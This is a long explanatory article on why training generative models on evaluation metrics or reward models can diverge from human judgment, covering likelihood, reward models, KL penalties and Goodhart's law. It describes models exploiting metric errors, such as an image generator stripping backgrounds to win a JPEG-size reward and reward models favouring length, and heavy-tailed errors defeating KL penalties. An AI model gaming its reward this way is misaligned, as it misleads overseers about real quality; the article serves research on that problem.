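# Why training generative models on their evaluation metrics can diverge from human judgment

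## What are training objectives, test-time metrics and human judgment?

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code. Their developers use three measures of how well they perform. The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the model's parameters to improve. An *evaluation metric*, or test-time metric, is a score that a program computes on finished outputs to estimate their quality. *Human judgment* means people's ratings, error annotations or choices between outputs.

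For most products, human judgment is the measure that matters most, but it is slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore usually train on one *proxy* (a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they care about) and test on another. Since at least 2010, researchers have tried training directly on the test-time metric to close some of the gap between the training objective and human judgment. This usually improves the metric, but quite often people don't prefer the resulting outputs.

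### A summariser and an image generator

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a system at OpenAI that condenses a Reddit post into fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They had 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post. A human-made text like this, with which a metric compares the model's output, is a *reference*. The ordinary way to train a summariser on such data is next-word likelihood:

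$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the post, $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the words of the reference summary, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, and if the probability is one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Training reduces the total loss over the whole dataset.

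The usual metric for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with the reference. To measure human judgment, Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to read a post and pick the better of two summaries. Their paper describes both next-word training and ROUGE as rough proxies for summary quality.

The other running example is an image generator, which turns a written prompt into a picture. Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real image, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) gives the loss as the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$, where $t$ marks how much noise the program added. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This loss doesn't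 measure whether anyone likes the picture, and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) starts from that complaint.

### Metrics, and ways of asking people

The oldest text metrics count overlapping words. BLEU, from machine translation, mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, while ROUGE more often measures how much of the reference appears in the output. A *learned metric* is a trained model, usually fitted to human ratings. For example, the LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues used, was trained on 176,000 ratings of images. FID, which *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) calls the dominant metric for image generation, measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, using statistics of the features that a fixed neural network extracts from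 them. It does not score individual images. Other metrics measure how well an image matches its prompt. One of these, CLIPScore, compares a network's encoding of the image with its encoding of the text.

Human judgments can also differ depending on the question asked. In a pairwise choice, the annotator sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, report that annotators agree more on such comparisons in some cases, but the comparisons show only which output is better, and both may be bad. A rating scale measures the quality of each output on its own, but the answers are less consistent. Stiennon and colleagues used both methods, asking labellers to choose between pairs of summaries and to score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

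Error annotation takes more work because the annotator marks each mistake in the output, often with its type and severity. It can catch faults, such as invented information, that a quick reader might miss in fluent text. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite work by Maynez and others in which over 70% of machine-written one-sentence summaries contained invented information.

Human judgments also depend on the question raters are asked. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) trained an image generator on CLIPScore and then asked 80 raters which of three images best fit the prompt, not which they preferred overall. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured overall preference on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two images without being told which model made each one. After training on a mix of automatic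 scores, including one fitted to about 5 million such votes, the image generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points of Elo, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 60% of votes against the original model.

People disagree even when their judgments are collected carefully. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored them throughout, but the labellers matched the researchers' choices only 77% of the time. The researchers matched one another 73% of the time. So no metric for this task could agree with everyone's judgment in every case.

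### Why researchers wanted to train on the metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticize a mismatch between next-word training and evaluation. The training loss scores one word at a time, while BLEU or ROUGE scores the whole output, so lowering the loss may not raise the metric.

The other complaint is that the model receives different input in training than in use. During training, it predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, which are always correct, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong. Ranzato and colleagues named this discrepancy *exposure bias* and argued that errors would quickly pile up, since one bad word puts the model in a situation its training never covered.

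*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* proposed an early remedy, mixing some of the model's own words into the training input. Ranzato and colleagues noticed a flaw in it. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next target is still the reference's fifth word, so the training step pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

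He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by having a language model continue two kinds of opening: real Wikipedia text and text the model had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of real text should be clearly better, and the gap should widen with longer openings. The BLEU scores of the two kinds differed by 0.3% or less at every opening length from 20 to 60 words. Scrambling the word order of the real openings made a bigger difference, about 6 to 10%, but the model still continued them with fairly good text. He and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, and concluded overall that exposure bias causes some loss, but a limited one that does not grow along the text.

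That result is for open-ended prose, where a slightly odd sentence does little harm to the next. For long chains of dependent steps, however, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's past errors, left in its context, lead to further errors, and that trimming the context to recent turns helps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, the effect appears regardless of model size but goes away when the model reasons at length before it answers.

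Both complaints lead to the same new objective. Draw outputs from the model itself, score them with the metric, and maximise the average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $D$ is the collection of inputs, $y$ is an output the model generates for input $x$, and $r$ is the metric. Exposure bias is a reason to train on the model's own samples, but it is not a reason to trust ROUGE or any other choice of $r$. Under likelihood training, a model that minimised $L$ perfectly would reproduce the full variety of human summaries, whereas a model that maximises $J$ can put all its probability on a single top-scoring output per input.

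### Four ways for a metric to shape the output

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. If the metric is a smooth function of the output, backpropagation can run from the score back through the pixels and the sampling steps to the parameters. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) did this for image generators through the full sampling procedure. FID can also be used as a loss in this way. This doesn't work directly for text generators, because picking a word is a discrete choice, and BLEU and ROUGE are based on counts, which don't provide a usable gradient.

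*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that the method reached higher CLIP and aesthetic scores sooner than reinforcement learning did, though these scores are not human ratings. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with using the method on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The computer must store the network's intermediate values for every sampling step, which is infeasible for large models. The gradient also passes through a long product of matrices, which can make it grow or shrink exponentially. Most practical versions therefore send the gradient through only a few of the steps.

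**Policy-gradient reinforcement learning.** This family of methods needs only the score itself, so any metric will do. The trick is to differentiate the model's probabilities and leave the metric alone. For a single input, $J$ is the sum over all possible outputs of $p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of that sum is again an average over the model's own samples:

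$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, (r(x,y) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right]$$

This is REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues built on. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected score. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. During training, the model writes a summary, which is then scored. If the summary scores 0.30 and the baseline is 0.22, the update makes every word in it a little more probable. If it scores below the baseline, the update makes every word less probable. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is almost the same update as in next-word training, except that the target is the word the model chose and the score determines the update's sign and size. Because the same score applies to every word, the update raises the probability of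 a false name in a high-scoring summary along with the words around it.

REINFORCE also fails when it starts from a random model. With some 10,000 words to choose from at each position, such a model almost never produces anything worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge in reasonable time. They instead started with a likelihood-trained model, applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output, and then extended it to earlier words. Since then, metric training has mostly been *post-training*, meaning further training of a generator that already works.

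Black and colleagues applied the method to images by treating each denoising step as one choice, like the choice of a word in text generation. One of their rewards was higher for images with smaller JPEG files, a property people wouldn't normally describe in a prompt. The generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained.

When a learned metric supplies the training signal, it goes by the name of *reward model*. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two do the same job under different names, in research fields that seldom cite each other, although metrics tend to be specialised and reward models have to cover many tasks. Stiennon and colleagues fitted theirs to pairwise choices by minimising

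$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A summary that scores one point above its rival thus has a predicted 73% chance of being the labeller's choice.

They did not maximise that score alone. They subtracted a penalty based on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution, $p$, lies from another, $q$:

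$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Take $p$ as the tuned model and $q$ as the model before tuning. Draw outputs from $p$, check how much more probable each one is under $p$ than under $q$, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two models are identical and has no upper limit. With the penalty, the reward for a summary becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

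and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

**Selection among samples.** In *best-of-n selection*, the model draws $n$ outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The user receives metric-optimised text even though the model's parameters don't change. The shift is modest. If no two outputs tie, the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the ordinary ones is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 1.8 for 16 samples and 4.5 for 256, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to push one experimental summariser to a KL of 250. Developers apply a milder form of selection in nearly every project when they train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best validation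 score.

Developers can use a metric to **filter training data**. Black and colleagues repeatedly generated images, discarded those below a score threshold, and trained the generator on the rest with the usual denoising loss. A softer variant kept every image but gave more weight to those with high scores. Both methods raised the target score less than policy gradients did for the same number of scored images, on all three rewards compared, though people did not judge the results. Developers can also apply a score threshold to human-made data before training starts, in which case the metric affects the outputs without appearing in the training objective.

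## Do ordinary training losses track what people prefer any better?

Ordinary training losses, such as next-word likelihood for text and squared error for images, are also proxies for what people prefer, so a developer who leaves ROUGE or an aesthetics score out of training because they distrust it is still training on a proxy. Likelihood depends on how much probability a model gives to human-made examples, whereas people judge what the model itself produces, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

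### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show this with a simple construction. Take a good image model $p$ and a source of pure noise $q$, and build a generator that uses the noise 99% of the time. For any real image $x$,

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

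The mixture therefore loses at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, of log-likelihood per image (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). By comparison, the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats even on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Each of those images has 3,072 colour values, so the mixture loses at most 0.0015 nats per value. A model could therefore have a higher likelihood than another even if 99 in 100 of its images were static.

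The loss is small because the generator chooses between the good model and the noise only once per image. Likewise, a summariser that wrote gibberish for 99 posts in 100 would lose at most 4.61 nats per summary, or about 0.1 nats per token for a 48-token summary.

A model can also make convincing pictures but have a terrible likelihood on new images. For example, a program that stores its training images and returns one at random, with noise too faint to see, gives almost no probability to any image it hasn't stored.

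Both systems are contrived, and the two measures may well agree for ordinary models. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and others in which human observers more often mistook samples for pieces of real images when the samples came from models with higher likelihood. But the pieces were small, and every model was trained on likelihood. The correlation may disappear when some models have a different training objective.

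### Covering the data or concentrating on part of it

Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, or *forward* KL. *Reverse* KL swaps the two, so it averages over the model's outputs instead of the real data. Real models never match the data perfectly, and the two measures penalise different errors.

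Suppose half of all real pictures show cats and half show dogs. Model A produces 25% cats, 25% dogs and 50% static. Its forward KL is log(0.5/0.25), or 0.69 nats, but its reverse KL is infinite because real data never contain static. Model B produces only cats. Its reverse KL is 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to dogs. Forward KL therefore favours models that cover everything, even if they produce some junk, while reverse KL favours models that produce typical outputs, even if they miss whole categories. People who look at one picture at a time would prefer model B and could not tell that it never produces dogs.

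Theis and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. The likelihood fit put much of its probability in regions without data, while the fits from two other objectives covered only one cluster.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) explain that text sampled directly from a language model is often bad because likelihood training gives good sentences a high probability but does not ensure that everything with a fair share of the probability is good. They had 146 crowdworkers rate almost 10,000 continuations written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and turned the results into over 38,000 paired ratings. Text sampled directly from the model was the most varied and had the lowest quality.

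### Why the most probable text is often dull

When random samples are poor, an alternative is to search for the text that the model considers most probable. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step, and *beam search* keeps several promising partial texts and extends them in parallel. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested both methods on GPT-2 Large in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave the model the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and compared them with human text.

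One of their measures was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of picking from 12 equally likely tokens. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and beam search output 1.48, so the model gave the beam search output a much higher probability per token. That output was also repetitive, with 28.94% of the beam search passages ending in a loop, compared with 73.66% of the greedy ones and 0.28% of human texts. Each time a phrase was repeated, the model gave a higher probability to another repetition.

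Those figures are automatic counts, but Holtzman and colleagues also collected human ratings. For each method, 20 annotators rated how typical each of 200 passages was. The researchers combined these ratings with the model's probabilities into a score for how hard it is to tell machine text from human text. Plain sampling scored 0.67, and their own method, *nucleus sampling*, scored 0.97. Nucleus sampling draws each token only from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%, which excludes the least likely tokens. They did not report this score for greedy decoding or beam search.

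Even a good model's most probable text can be bad because it can be atypical, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but we would expect to see about 60. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) calls the same effect in text the "bad mode problem". Holtzman and colleagues add a reason specific to language: people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving to less predictable words.

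Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, each 30 tokens long, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, which works out to a perplexity of about 7, and then fell, a pattern they call the *likelihood trap*. In one example, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 reads like normal sports news, while one at −14 repeats the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples had a log-likelihood above the peak, so the trap mainly affects systems that search for probable text. Likelihood also didn't capture everything the raters cared about. When the researchers paired samples of equal likelihood, raters preferred those drawn with a mild bias towards probable tokens at each step.

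Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, suggest that the peak should be where a text's negative log-probability is close to the model's *entropy*, the average for text sampled from the model, because such text seems human. To test this, they had five crowdworkers rate each of 200 texts per decoding method, for both stories and summaries. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than those outside that range, and the badly rated ones were mostly too predictable.

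Dullness and repetition are less of a problem in tasks with a narrower range of good answers, but they still occur. Meister and colleagues cite a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that translation models often assign their highest probability to the empty string. The probability of a good translation is split among many possible wordings, so each one can be less probable than the single empty output.

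### What later studies of text have changed

The basic finding has held up. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), using human ratings published in 2025, reports that people rated human-written text highest, nucleus sampling second and beam search last. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) better explains why cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens helps. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur in that position. So some of the junk in plain samples comes from errors in the model's small probabilities.

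*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that likelihood is a poor score for finished text. Researchers often evaluate text diffusion models by using GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of their outputs, and lower is supposed to be better. Franca and Tong wrote a program that only cycles through the 400 most common tokens, and it scored 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of a trained model called Plaid. Nine people also made 300 comparisons between short passages from twelve trained models and real web text. The model with the lowest perplexity ranked ninth of the twelve, and the three with the highest perplexity ranked last. The exact ranks are uncertain because there were only a few dozen comparisons per model, but the pattern resembles the likelihood trap, in which very improbable text is bad but the most probable text is not the best.

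Likelihood and preference agree better on smaller choices, such as word order. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, which of two orderings of a sentence sounded more natural, and compared their ratings with the models' scores. Most of the models that correlated better with people were base models, which are trained only to predict text, rather than instruction-tuned versions. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators also tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Likelihood is therefore a better proxy for annotators' votes than the older studies suggest, but the votes themselves favour conventional answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cautions against correcting for this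 simply by making text less predictable, since text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

### Why squared error makes images blurry

Suppose a program has to guess the brightness of a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If it guesses black or white, its expected squared error is 0.5. If it guesses mid-grey, the error is always 0.25. Grey minimises the expected loss, even though the pixel is never grey. For a whole image, the guess that minimises expected squared error is the average of all the originals that fit the input, which is blurry because it mixes many different sharp textures.

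The diffusion models described earlier also train on squared error, but their outputs are not usually blurry. The best noise prediction at each step is an average, but the sampler uses it only to move a little way towards a picture. It then predicts again from a noisy image that could have come from fewer originals. Blurring is clearest in tasks where a network must produce its answer in one step, such as *super-resolution*, which turns a small image into a larger one.

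Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained the same network in two ways to enlarge images fourfold. One version, SRResNet, minimised squared error. The other, SRGAN, minimised a mixture of two other losses. The first compared the output with the original using the features of a pretrained network, and the second came from a *discriminator*, another network trained to tell enlarged images from real ones. Twenty-six raters then scored the results for 100 test images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), without being asked how closely they matched the originals.

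SRResNet scored 27.58 decibels on PSNR, a logarithmic measure that rises as squared error falls, and SRGAN scored 25.16. SRGAN's squared error was roughly 75% higher. But the raters gave SRGAN an average of 3.56 and SRResNet 2.29, with the original images at 4.46. On a set of five images, the gap between the two models was much smaller, with SRGAN at 3.58 and SRResNet at 3.37.

Ledig and colleagues tested seven methods that did not use a discriminator, from copying pixels (25.02 decibels, rated 1.11) up to SRResNet, and people's ratings put all seven in the same order as PSNR did. The two orders differed only when the comparison included a method with a different objective.

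### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a better measure of similarity can reduce the problem but not remove it. They distinguish *distortion*, the average dissimilarity between a restored image and its original, from *perceptual quality*, which is how closely the restored images as a group match the distribution of real ones. Perceptual quality determines how well an ideal observer could tell restored images from real ones. It measures realism, so it need not match every preference people have.

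Let $X$ be the original, $Y$ the damaged input and $\hat{X}$ the restoration. If a developer accepts an average distortion $\Delta$ of at most $D$, the smallest possible gap in realism is

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two distributions. Relaxing the limit $D$ keeps every method that was allowed before and adds more, so $P(D)$ can only fall or stay level. In general it does fall, because the method with the lowest distortion is not realistic. When several originals could have produced the same input, real images vary, but a method that minimises distortion gives its one best answer every time.

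Minimizing squared error gives the average of the possible originals. If only an exact match counts as correct, the best answer is the most probable original, and rarer ones disappear. Blau and Michaeli showed this with noisy images of handwritten digits and added blanks. Only about one image in eleven was blank, but as the noise increased, the most probable answer was increasingly often a blank. Because the blanks were all identical and the digits all differed, the blank was more common than any single digit image. The empty translation can be the most probable one for the same reason.

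The curve is also convex, so the last small reductions in distortion reduce realism the most. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. In the black-or-white pixel example, guessing at random gives an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25, but the guesses are distributed exactly like real pixels.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution methods, using an automatic realism score instead of human raters, and found the trade-off with six distortion measures. The trade-off tended to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image. The theory has since become standard in compression research, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the version that adds file size as a third quantity.

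Choosing images by their likelihood tends to favour simple ones. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards their most probable images and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the models' likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the most likely 10,000 of 12,000 generated images and found that this favoured simple pictures with clean backgrounds over good ones. Black and colleagues' reward for small JPEG files had much the same effect. The two likelihood papers relied on inspection and automatic measures, not on ratings.

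### What likelihood does secure

Likelihood on new human-made data is still a sound measure of how well a model fits that data. A model can't raise its likelihood score by repeating one safe output, because it would then give almost no probability to everything else. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on example answers with the likelihood loss preserved the variety of a model's outputs, while a common method of training on preferences reduced it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on example answers can leave outputs either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

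A model with good likelihood can be useful even when its unprompted samples are bad. Theis and colleagues use their mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise to fill in the missing part of a real image. The visible part is vastly more probable under the good model than under the noise, so nearly all the weight shifts to the good model, and the completion is almost as good as the good model's alone. A language model continuing a well-written prompt can benefit in the same way.

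Likelihood and squared error are stable to train on, because the target is a fixed set of examples and each one provides a usable gradient from the start. Ledig and colleagues started SRGAN from the trained SRResNet to keep it from settling on a bad solution, just as Ranzato and colleagues started REINFORCE from a likelihood-trained model. Some developers also keep a likelihood term in the loss while they train on a metric.

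## Why can a metric that agrees with people stop agreeing once it is optimised?

Researchers usually trust a metric because its scores correlate with human ratings of outputs from existing systems. Training on the metric or using it for best-of-n selection favours outputs with unusually high scores, which are rare or absent in the rated sample. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how quality changes when optimisation pushes scores far above those in the sample.

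### What a correlation with human ratings measures

Machine translation researchers run this check every year at the Conference on Machine Translation. Teams submit translation systems, and annotators rate samples of each system's output from 0 to 100. The organisers average the ratings into one human score per system, then compare these scores with each metric's scores using Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when the two sets lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relationship. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 results and found that one or two very bad systems could account for much of a high correlation.

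BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human scores across 22 English-to-German systems, but two of those systems were much worse than the rest, and without them the correlation was 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source sentence and needs no reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 could distinguish a terrible system from the rest but was useless for ranking the other 20, which is what a developer improving a good system needs. Outliers can also make a good metric look worse. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one bad system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

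The conference organisers had also noticed that for 7 of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below when they looked only at the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues found that correlations over any four systems of similar quality were unstable, so samples this small can't show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. In German-to-English translation, for example, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1.

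Correlation also doesn't show how often a metric ranks two systems wrongly. Across 1,362 pairs of systems, a gain of 1 to 2 BLEU points, typical of published papers at the time, corresponded to a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. For each of the five metrics compared, more than half of its errors were shared by all the other four, so a second metric is a weaker check on the first than it may seem.

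### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

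In *regressional* Goodhart, which occurs with any inexact metric, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a program keeps the summary that a reward model scores highest out of 100, that summary is probably better than average but not as good as its score suggests.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches outputs so unusual that the relationship between metric and quality no longer holds. The likelihood trap is an example, because people's ratings fell for the most probable texts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data, so it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

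*Causal* Goodhart can occur when a metric correlates with quality only because both have a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give long answers high scores. Optimising that score produces longer answers without making them better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals than whoever chose the metric. If a public leaderboard ranked text generators by perplexity, a developer who only wanted first place could submit something like Franca and Tong's program, which cycles through common tokens.

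The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether regressional Goodhart belongs in the taxonomy, since it may just be the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. If a metric's errors only make real gains smaller than measured gains, optimising it is still worthwhile, but if they make the outputs worse, a developer should stop or not start. Simple models can show which assumptions lead to each outcome.

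### Independent errors can waste the optimisation

Suppose a metric is the sum of quality and an error, $M = Q + E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between metric and quality is then 0.71. A program draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest $M$.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average. $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's metric is about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 4.6. The winner's expected quality, given its score $m$, is

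$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, m$$

Both variances are 1, so half of the measured gain is real and the rest is luck. The winner's quality is about 2.3, whereas selecting on quality itself would have given 3.24. Even with the metric, drawing more outputs keeps raising expected quality.

The correlation does decline, though, to about 0.25 among the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that it goes to zero as the score threshold rises, even though average quality keeps rising. They show that this also holds when the normally distributed errors are correlated with quality, as long as quality varies more than the errors do, and call this case "benign". So when people rate only a system's highest-scoring outputs, optimisation may still be helping even if their ratings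 barely correlate with the metric.

Now keep quality the same and change the error to a *heavy-tailed* one, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. One output in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. In a batch of 1,000, the largest error is about 56 on average, while the best quality is only about 3.2. The highest-scoring output is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that output's quality is close to average.

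| Outputs drawn | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 177 | 0.03 |

An ordinary validation study could easily miss this problem. If people rated 100 random outputs, there would be about a 90% chance that none had an error above 30.

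With the heavy-tailed error, the selected output's quality falls as the number of samples grows from 100 to 10,000, but not below zero, the average for an unselected output. When the error is independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. More samples can therefore undo the earlier gains from best-of-n selection, but they can't make outputs worse on average than no selection, however extreme the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the term "strong Goodhart's law" when the error's power-law tail is thicker than that of quality, because higher scores then go with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs.

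Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that the error $E$ is independent of quality $Q$ and *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Very high quality must also be so much rarer than very large errors that, for some $p > 1$, the ratio $t^p \Pr(Q > t) / \Pr(E > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. Under these conditions, the average quality of outputs that score above $t$ approaches the average quality of all outputs as $t$ grows. If large errors instead become rare faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

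### What heavy tails mean for KL penalties

Developers often add a KL penalty to limit the damage from a reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, because a tuned model can then reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

To see how, take the error with a $1/x^2$ tail again. About one output in a trillion scores above a million, and such outputs score 2 million on average. If a tuned model produces them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by 20. Its KL divergence from the original model is only

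$$10^{-5} \log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} - 10^{-5} \approx 0.00015 \text{ nats}$$

For a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 200 nats. The heavy-tailed score can rise this much with almost no divergence, and average quality hardly changes because almost all the outputs are the same as before.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely produce a different model, and are more worried about setups that hold KL to a set target. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-reward token sequences reached a score of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The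 sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and larger reward models may behave differently.

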